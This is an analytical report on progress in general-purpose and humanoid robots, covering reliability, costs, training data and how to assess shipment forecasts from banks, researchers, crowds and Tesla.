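Stretch robots have now unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At 99% reliability, the fleet would fail about 8,000 times a week, and at 99.9%, about 800 times. We could learn which figure is closer from a customer's own records, but not from interviews.

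Package sorting has changed the most since February. In May, Figure pitted one of its humanoids against an intern in a live ten-hour sorting contest, and the intern won by only 192 packages (Imperatrice, 2026, *« C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera »*). The robot had gone from a quarter of human speed to nearly matching it. However, this was a company event with one human opponent, and the totals don't show how many packages went the wrong way. Other makers' robots are getting faster too. Humanoids from the Beijing company Robot Era sort more than 1,000 parcels an hour (闫, 2026, *Humanoid robots sort over 1,000 parcels per hour*).

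In March, Xiaomi's humanoid robots had a 90.2% success rate on some tasks in its electric-car factory, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). After four months of adjustments, the rate was 98%, according to *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (TechNode, 2026). The failure rate therefore fell from 9.8% to 2%, halving roughly every seven or eight weeks. At that pace, the success rate on these tasks would reach 99.9% around March 2027. The pace may well not hold, because the last failures tend to be rare events that appear in few recordings.

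In November, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts for an eight-hour shift without a reported malfunction, but the company declined to say how many parts they sorted. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, contrasts this with a more informative trial by AgiBot, which put six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Four finished, one left the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin it could not get around, and one could not manage the shelf-stocking. The six completed 1,730 tasks, roughly a dozen an hour for each robot. Neely recommends that buyers ask for the exception log, a record of how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

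Homes are still much harder. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's latest model completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The score is close to Physical Intelligence's 52%, but it is better evidence of transfer because the homes were new to the robots. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in April Stanford's AI Index put the failure rate on household tasks at about 88%. The Figure and AI Index tests are too different to show a trend, but in both the robots failed too often for a household to leave them to work alone.

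### General AI models as robot controllers

In late 2026, general-purpose language models turned out to be surprisingly good at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, an employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five iterations it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. A model like this takes in camera images, writes commands or code for the robot, checks the result and tries again.

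*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, with no training for any of them. Success depended mostly on the task.

| Task | Successes | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 | 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 | 4 |
| Navigation and search, on one mobile robot | 9 | 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 | 11 |

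One model controlled eight machines, which is impressive transfer, but people still had to do some of the preparation. On a pair of dexterous hands, the model failed all three grasps at first, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote basic grasping routines for it. It was also very slow. A single handling trial on the humanoid took more than an hour, and the model spent about 90% of that time deliberating. In simulation, the researchers could raise success rates by allowing ten times as many steps, but real robots overheated, hit protective stops or dropped things they could not pick up again. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) lists similar weaknesses in precision, fast movement and two-armed coordination.

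The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026, in Chinese). GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The success rate more than doubled, but failures cost an employer money, and the failure rate fell only from about 80% to 59%.

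Ability also varies widely from task to task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor line. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), also in Chinese, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, whose first ten scenarios come from real jobs such as making milk tea and working a till.

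### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and works for 15,000 hours before it wears out, which is a little over two years at 20 hours a day. The figures are illustrative, but the price is within the current range, since Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 and Figure's latest humanoid $130,000. Each hour of operation then costs

$50,000 / 15,000 = $3.33

A robot that works at a quarter of human speed takes four hours to do one hour of human work, so that work costs $13.33 before supervision, which costs $30 per supervisor-hour.

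| Robots per supervisor | Robot | Supervision | Total per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $13.33 | $24.00 | $37.33 |
| 20 | $13.33 | $6.00 | $19.33 |

If the worker a robot replaces also costs $30 an hour, the robot saves money only when one supervisor can oversee at least eight robots. With 1,000 actions a shift and five-minute rescues, that requires about 98.8% reliability. Overseeing twenty robots requires about 99.5%. Under these assumptions, Xiaomi's 98% would be slightly too low, and Figure's 56% in homes would be far too low.

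Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main bottleneck, partly because robots can work long days. But long days don't help with supervision, because a slow robot takes up more of the supervisor's time for each piece of work. At full human speed, the same robot with one supervisor for every five robots would cost $9.33 an hour instead of $37.33. If Figure's progress in package sorting carries over to paid work, it will cut costs sharply even if reliability doesn't improve.

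The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs, installation and computing. Computing costs little for a small model that runs on the robot, but it is prohibitively expensive for the largest general models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a real-robot test in which the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or $230 an hour.

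Robots should get cheaper as makers gain experience. A learning curve describes this as a constant percentage fall in price with each doubling of cumulative output, the total number ever made:

P = P₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here P₀ is the starting price, r is the fraction by which the price falls with each doubling, and n is the number of doublings. If the price falls by a fifth each time, six doublings reduce it to 0.8⁶, or 26%, of P₀, so the $50,000 robot then costs about $13,100. With twenty robots per supervisor, an hour of human-equivalent work drops from $19.33 to $9.50. With five robots per supervisor, it drops only from $37.33 to $27.50, because the cost of supervision doesn't fall.

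The assumed fall of a fifth per doubling means that the price halves about every three doublings. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on AI and physical production, collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs. Hardware industries take one to two and a half, and the economy as a whole takes about three. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its raw data. At ARK's rate, six doublings would leave less than 2% of the original price, which is hard to believe because robots contain so many motors and gears.

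### The shortage of training data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable store of data on physical movement exists. Internet videos don't record forces or joint positions, simulation works better for walking than for handling objects, and an hour of teleoperation yields only an hour of data.

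A hundred thousand years of reading is about 877 million hours. Maxam reports that Xiaomi trained its robot model on 100,000 hours of real-world robot data, roughly one nine-thousandth as many. The comparison is loose, since an hour of camera images and joint readings holds far more raw data than an hour of reading, but there is still a shortage of robot data.

Companies are spending money to make up for the shortage of robot data. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Figure's model completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes when its training included data on human behaviour, and 9% when it didn't. If outside testers confirm that result, film of people can replace much of the missing robot data. GPT-6 Astra's results also weaken Goldberg's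 argument, because the model handled rigid objects on real robots without any robot demonstrations of the tasks.

Goldberg's own solution is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. A fleet of 50,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 877 million hours of data in less than two and a half years. Much of that data would be repetitive, though, and a robot that sorts parcels all day would collect little that is useful for kitchen work.

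Businesses can already do a small version of this. Physical Intelligence's customers record demonstrations, train a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), one customer, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of this process. Four days is a short time to set up a factory job that will last a year, but new household tasks come up every day, so the shortage of data should delay home robots much more than factory ones.

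### Touch, and robots that fall over

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people at work. People constantly adjust their grip using the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand, and video does not record what those receptors sense.

The Robot Olympics results count against the strong form of this argument. The roboticist who devised the challenge expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require sensing force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, and he admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" such systems, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug.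 Cameras seem to be enough for a robot to succeed some of the time, but nobody has shown that they are enough for it to succeed 99.9% of the time. Figure has already put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips.

Brooks also warns that large walking robots are dangerous and advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one. A walking robot has to keep moving to balance, and when it falls it releases a lot of energy. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it about eight times as heavy. It also falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground or a person with about 16 times the energy.

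Makers can avoid much of this danger by using wheels, building smaller robots or keeping people out of the area. A problem specific to legged robots need not delay the useful-work threshold by much, because the threshold counts general-purpose robots of any shape. The danger is harder to avoid in hospitals and homes, which have stairs, narrow corridors and frail people.

### The case from larger models and more data

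Optimists expect robotics to follow language processing, where large models trained on broad data overtook programs built for a single task. Some evidence supports this. Rivière and Denain report that in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones at the Toyota Research Institute, a broadly trained model matched or beat models built for single tasks on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence says that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller hardware, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Amazon now runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

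Playground, an evaluation company, measures progress by the odds that the best available controller outscores π0, which led in October 2024, on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 per task. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter of them.

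The slower projection deserves more weight. The faster trend covers less than three months, and most of the jump came from two language models released within eight days of each other. Dedicated robot models, which are much cheaper to run, have stayed on the slower trend.

A language model can also supervise a cheaper robot model. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a robot model's success rate on one simulated benchmark rose from 7% to 26% when GPT-6 Astra reviewed its proposed movements. The pair reached 54% when they could also consult training demonstrations, but used about seven times as much computing. Researchers at Anthropic found that supervision usually lowered performance slightly and helped mainly on tasks that the robot model could not do alone. The two findings are compatible, because a robot model that succeeds on only 7% of tasks has few successes for supervision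 to disrupt.

Even if better models bring robots to 99.9% success on common factory tasks in 2027, robots would probably not reach the useful-work threshold until several years later. Factories and warehouses still receive few humanoids, and employers would have to test the robots, rearrange their sites and order far more of them before robots could fill a million jobs.

### Advanced AI and the industrial explosion

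Forethought argues that advanced AI will speed up robotics and production. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving advice in real time, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the manual work, including building more robots, which makes growth self-reinforcing. Much later, very small machines could double their numbers in days or weeks. Forethought expects this to begin after a similar explosion in software and to move more slowly, because physical data is expensive, the real world causes delays, and factories take longer to build than AI models take to train.

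The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Forethought estimates that the first doubling with abundant AI labour would take about one year. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturers, which produce about half the value of their physical capital each year. At that rate they could reproduce their capital in roughly two years, and better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.

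The other calculation starts from a manual worker's yearly pay of about $40,000. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's productivity does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly raises the time the robot population takes to double to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

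Both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, which is still in doubt. If the robot in the second calculation works day and night but at a quarter of an average worker's speed, it earns $30,000 a year and takes more than three years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of supervision. The feedback loop can therefore start only after developers have mostly solved the problems of speed and reliability. Even then, the limits on factories and parts still apply.

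GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for Forethought's view, because a general-purpose model proved useful for robots within weeks of its release. But in Playground's data, most language models are about as good with robots as their coding scores predict, while GPT-6.2 Astra is far better. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, the recent jump came partly from investment in robotics, and further jumps depend on companies continuing to pay for it.

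AI-directed human labour could also delay paid robot work. If AI makes human workers several times more productive, as Forethought expects, employers will compare robots with those more productive workers, so a robot that would save money today might not save any.

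## Reading forecasts by analysts, experts, crowds and manufacturers

Published forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2035 range from about 700,000 to 30 million. Market analysts produce most of the numbers, but AI researchers, amateur forecasters and robot makers have also given dates, often for different events. Before using a forecast, a planner should know how the forecaster arrived at it, who gains if people believe it, and how similar forecasts turned out.

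### Market analysts

An analyst usually starts with the potential market, meaning the number of robots customers could use if the machines worked well enough. The analyst then assumes an adoption curve, which gives the share of that market that buys each year. Such curves are typically S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. An assumed price turns robots into money:

Revenue in a year = potential market × share that buys that year × price

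Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) is an example of the first step. The bank's analysts assumed that humanoids could replace 5% to 15% of workers in car manufacturing and in dangerous jobs such as disaster rescue. They estimated potential demand at 1.1 to 3.5 million robots, which implies that these fields have about 22 million jobs and that each robot replaces one worker. The top of the range is about three times the bottom because the assumed share varies by a factor of three, and nobody could have measured that share when hardly any humanoids were working.

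*Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (Interact Analysis, 2026) gives the lowest of the main forecasts for 2035, just over 700,000 shipments, and expects a turning point in 2032. Humanoid shipments now double every seven or eight months. If makers ship about 54,000 this year, as the third-quarter pace suggests, they would reach 700,000 in 2035 by doubling shipments only every 29 months. Interact Analysis expects growth to slow because laboratories and entertainment companies buy most of today's robots, and it thinks their demand will grow only moderately. Real-world applications took only about 10% of production in 2025. The forecast also depends on better AI, clearer regulation and robots that pay for themselves.

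Berg Insight, a firm that studies connected devices, expects 26 million humanoids to ship a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). It puts shipments for all of 2026 at 16,000, but more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). The gap might exist because Berg Insight counts only full-size humanoids. It describes the companies in this market as developers of full-size humanoids, and its revenue figure works out at about $56,000 per robot, more than twice IDC's average for 2025.

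A simpler explanation is that the 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025 with the wrong year beside it. At Berg Insight's growth rate of 63.7% a year, it takes 15 years to get from 16,000 to 26 million, but 2026 to 2040 is only 14. The 16,000 also matches Counterpoint Research's count for 2025, although the high price per robot remains unexplained. The starting year hardly matters for the long run, because steady growth to 26 million in 2040 passes a million in 2034 either way. Berg Insight also expects humanoids to have 50.6 million mobile-network subscriptions in 2040, up from 5,000 in 2025. That figure matters for security planning because each connection is a possible way in for an attacker.

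The consultancy Roland Berger is much more optimistic. Its *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts revenue in 2035 of $300 billion in the baseline case, from 10 million robots a year, and $750 billion in the optimistic case, from 30 million. The $750 billion figure is hard to reproduce. The study's cost tables imply an even split between advanced and entry-level robots, and at its highest forecast prices, $30,000 and $10,000, 30 million robots would bring in $600 billion.

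Roland Berger also projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour. Suppose a $25,000 robot works for 15,000 hours. The purchase price alone comes to $1.67 an hour, which leaves 33 cents for everything else. To stay within that, a supervisor paid $30 an hour would have to look after 90 robots, even if electricity were free and the robots needed no repairs. Repairs are unlikely to be cheap, because Roland Berger also finds that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use.

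Goldman Sachs has revised its forecast the most. In early 2023 it predicted about 350,000 robots for 2035, and a year later it predicted 1.4 million. The bank explained that AI had improved faster than expected and that manufacturing costs had fallen by 40%, not the 15% to 20% it had projected. In 2026 it raised the forecast again, to 6.5 million, according to 龙玥's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用* (2026). The forecast has grown more than eighteenfold in under four years, so the current version needs a wide margin of error.

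In the same revision, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for 2026 from 51,000 humanoids to 75,000. Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped a little over 38,000 in the first nine months. To reach the new forecast, they would need to ship nearly 37,000 more in the last quarter, more than twice as many as in the third, so the old forecast may prove more accurate.

Morgan Stanley's humanoid forecast for China in 2026 has also risen quickly, from 14,000 in January to 28,000 and then to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times. The bank cited commercial results, government support and information from suppliers. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xpeng, Unitree and other makers were speeding up mass production at the time. The January forecast was far too low. Even the lowest half-year count implies that customers in China had received about 16,000 humanoids by the end of June, although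 Morgan Stanley's stricter definition excludes some of them.

The bank expects 446,000 shipments in China in 2030, which implies that shipments will double about every 15 months from now on. They currently double in roughly half that time. The bank's analysts have changed their forecast for this year much more than their estimate of how long fast growth can last.

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2035 | First year with a million |
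|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | not given | over 700,000 | after 2035 |
| Berg Insight | not given | not given | about 2034 |
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 | 6.5 million | about 2031 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 1 million | 10 million | 2030 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 3 million | 30 million | 2030 or earlier |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 | not given | after 2030 |

The dates for Berg Insight and Goldman Sachs assume steady growth between the years they publish.

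These forecasters largely agree on price. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about $21,000 per robot for Interact Analysis and Goldman Sachs in 2035 and for Berg Insight in 2040. Roland Berger's figures give $25,000 to $30,000. Almost all of the 43-fold spread in 2035 shipment forecasts therefore comes from the assumed speed of adoption, which has the least evidence behind it.

Banks, research firms and consultancies all have something to sell. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China, it also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, which makes precision robot parts, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). Goldman Sachs (2024) warns readers that it may have a conflict of interest that affects its objectivity. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots* (2026), a web page promoting the study,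 covers the question of how companies can make money by becoming suppliers, which the consultancy advises on. These interests mostly favour high forecasts, but they don't show which forecasts are right. Interact Analysis also sells reports on this market, and its forecast is the lowest.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116.

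The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job. The order of the questions may explain part of the 69-year gap. Before the question about all occupations, the researchers considered particular ones, such as surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made the obstacles more vivid. Quoting only one of the dates can make AI researchers look like optimists or sceptics.

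The answers were also unstable over time. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. A machine that can do a job in 2047 might not replace many workers until much later, so neither date is a forecast of the useful-work threshold. The researchers have less to gain from a particular date than a bank or a robot maker does, but most were not roboticists and have no special knowledge of gearboxes or factory budgets.

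The survey's questions about single physical tasks are more useful here because the answers are easier to check. In the 2016 round, researchers estimated when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. Their median answer was 5.6 years, or about the start of 2022. In February 2026, Epoch AI still graded laundry folding as validated only in the lab, so the forecast was at least four years too early. In the 2023 round, researchers expected it to take more than another decade for robots to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house.

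The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts repeatedly since 2025. Its median expert expected self-driving vehicles to make about 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The question measures actual use, and repeated surveys will show whether experts change their minds. But self-driving cars are only one, specialised kind of embodied AI agent.

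Goldman Sachs has also surveyed potential buyers. 龙玥 reports that about 40% of the executives surveyed expect general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years. Executives know their companies' budgets, which AI researchers don't. But their expectations don't commit them to ordering robots, and most of those surveyed don't expect that much automation in that period.

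### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can estimate the probability or date of an event. The site combines the estimates, and members earn reputation for accuracy. It has a series of robotics questions made with Epoch AI. *Questions by exmateriae*, which collects one member's questions, includes current estimates on robotics.

| Question | Current estimate | Forecasters |
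|---|---|---|
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| When will general-purpose robots manage to put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will see in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
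| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| Will a military deploy 5,000 robot dogs in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

The first estimate is the most relevant to production, because Denain and Rivière's highest projections assume a surge in demand, and a $500 billion project would be strong evidence of one. However, launching a project is much easier than spending the money. The estimate also moved by nine points in a single week, which can happen when a few of the 31 forecasters change their minds.

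The house-building estimate is surprising because furniture assembly was still at an early research stage in Epoch AI's assessment of current robots. The crowd expects robots to progress from there to building a whole house in about six years. It may be right about the speed of AI progress, but it consists of only 16 people, and people who choose to answer questions about robots may be more enthusiastic than most.

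In a note beside the ground-vehicle question, a forecaster puts Ukraine's deployments at 15,000 in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. To reach a million in 2030, that number would have to double about every nine and a half months for four years. A 25% chance is quite high for growth that fast, though drone numbers in the same war grew even faster after armies found a clear use for them.

A more popular Metaculus question is *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost under $20,000?* In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, so the main uncertainties are whether a cheap robot will learn from video and how well it must do so for the question to resolve yes.

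All of these robotics questions are still open, so nobody can yet measure the crowd's accuracy on them. The crowd can be very accurate on questions with a short horizon and plenty of data. For example, it estimated that Americans would spend $15.3 billion online on Cyber Monday 2026, and they spent $15.6 billion. That is weak evidence of how well it can forecast robots in 2032, because general-purpose robots lack the long statistical record that shopping has. None of the questions in the table directly covers the production threshold or the useful-work threshold, so a planner can use the answers only as indirect evidence about them.

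### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Robot makers know their own factories and orders better than any outsider, but they also need investors, customers and staff to believe in them. Tesla has given enough targets for its humanoid, Optimus, that outsiders can check some of them. The targets from 2024 and 2025 come from Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

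| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,000 or more robots at work in Tesla's factories in 2025 | No material use by January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | No evidence of even hundreds |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | No material use by January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Production to start before the end of 2026 | Early production had begun by October |
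| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Still open |

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that Optimus was still in research and development and Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way". The robots had done some basic tasks, mainly to learn. Heise's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive* finds little progress since mid-2024, when Musk showed a video of an Optimus sorting battery cells into a box. The January 2025 target was a poor forecast even though it concerned Tesla's own plans for the next eleven months.

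Musk became more cautious that month, predicting that production of Optimus and of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, would at first be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). Tesla then met its next target. By October it had installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, meant to build a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

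Optimus output is still unknown. Tesla's report for the third quarter gives no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that output has risen about tenfold in recent months, but it could still be low if it started from a small number.

Musk expects the Fremont line to take a year or longer to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that before other companies receive any robots, Tesla has to improve the AI and the hands, and make the robot durable enough not to wear out after a month of use. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. These would count towards the production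 threshold but do no paid work.

Tesla repeated the main dates at its shareholder meeting in December. It expects production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and has begun building a second, larger factory in Texas, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If the Fremont line reached its full rate then, Tesla alone would cross the production threshold in 2028 and would need a very large share of the precision reducers that suppliers currently plan to make that year.

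Tesla has strong reasons to present Optimus favourably. In January 2025, after a disappointing quarter, Musk told investors that the robot could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue", according to Fortune (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's net profit fell by 43% while its research spending rose by 69%, so it needs investors to believe in products that earn almost nothing yet. Delivering a million robots is also one of the milestones in Musk's 2025 pay award. These incentives could lead Tesla to hurry production and reach the production threshold sooner, without making the robots more useful.

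### Robotaxi promises

Forecasts for self-driving taxis provide a longer record. In 2016, Ford promised fully autonomous cars for ride-hailing in 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors planned to launch a service in 2019. In 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

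About 7,000 robotaxis were in commercial use worldwide in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026). That total covers all companies and is still less than 1% of Musk's figure for 2020. Ford shut down its self-driving partner Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) notes that Musk has made promises about autonomy for more than a decade and has fallen far behind on them.

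Driverless cars did eventually work. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. Tesla began using Cybercabs in its Austin service on 3 September 2026, and by the end of that month its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). Tesla staff still move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and the company hasn't finished the software that would let owners do it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

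Self-driving cars were delayed mostly because it was hard to make one skill, driving, reliable enough in varied surroundings. Manufacturing cannot explain the delay, because the industry already built tens of millions of cars a year. A general-purpose robot needs many skills, and its makers also have to build a new supply chain. Given that comparison, a gap of ten years or more between a convincing demonstration and a million working robots would not be surprising.

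There are reasons to expect factory robots to spread faster than robotaxis did. When a parcel-sorting robot fails, it usually drops a parcel, while a car that fails at speed can kill someone, so an employer can start with a less reliable robot and keep people out of its way. AI models are also far better than they were in 2016, and progress in one robot skill may now help with others. These reasons apply much less to homes and hospitals.

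Goldman Sachs expects about six million robotaxis in 2035. To reach that number, the fleet would have to double about once a year for ten years. The forecast has a stronger basis than the failed promises of the 2010s because it starts from an existing commercial service.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Some have a "no earlier than" year, some a "by" year, and some the label "not in my lifetime". The dates and yearly scoring make his forecasts easier to check than most. Brooks has sold robots for decades and now also has a reputation as a sceptic to protect.

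Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major American city would arrive no earlier than 2021, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix within a few months of that date. Musk had expected a million driverless cars by then. Brooks was much too pessimistic about the next step. He expected no service before 2032 that let passengers choose where to get in and out, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

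Brooks's predictions about robots are mostly still open. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, no earlier than 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes are the closest to such a demonstration so far, though the robots failed in 44% of them. Brooks also expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

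A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than it looks, because it is wrong only if the event happens before the stated year. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention that doesn't exist yet would have made no errors so far. Brooks's predictions with both an early and a late year, like the one about hands, are a fairer test of his judgement. They are also more useful to a planner, who needs a latest expected date for the robots' arrival as well as an earliest one.

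### Too few robots, too much useful work

The past forecasts suggest that people underestimate how many robots will ship and overestimate how much work the robots will do. Morgan Stanley's January forecast and Goldman Sachs' repeated increases to its forecasts point to underestimated shipments, while Tesla's factory plans, the robotaxi promises and the researchers' date for laundry point to overestimated work.

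Some of the evidence doesn't fit this pattern. Tesla overestimated its own 2025 production by a factor of at least ten, and Goldman Sachs' latest figure for 2026 looks too high. Brooks underestimated robotaxis. The sample is also small, and forecasts that were badly wrong are easier to remember than those that were about right. The pattern holds better within particular groups. Analysts have tended to underestimate shipments for the whole industry, and companies have tended to overestimate what their own machines would soon do.

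The two errors may have a common cause. An analyst who derives demand from the number of jobs a robot could fill assumes that customers will wait for a useful robot, but laboratories, entertainment companies and local governments have already bought thousands of humanoids that could do little paid work. Investors didn't wait either. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains how an annual review of the field predicted that investment in humanoids would fall because the companies had no proven product. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and Figure's valuation went from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months. The review now treats funding and commercial success as separate questions because the two can diverge for several years.

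A forecaster could respond by moving the analysts' production dates earlier and the companies' useful-work dates later. That is sensible for the next two or three years, while research, entertainment and publicly funded buyers still account for most sales, but it becomes risky near the production threshold. These buyers took about 17,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, and nobody has shown that they would take several hundred thousand a year. At that scale, most of the robots would have to do work worth what they cost. If they can't, the forecasts that analysts have just raised will prove too high.

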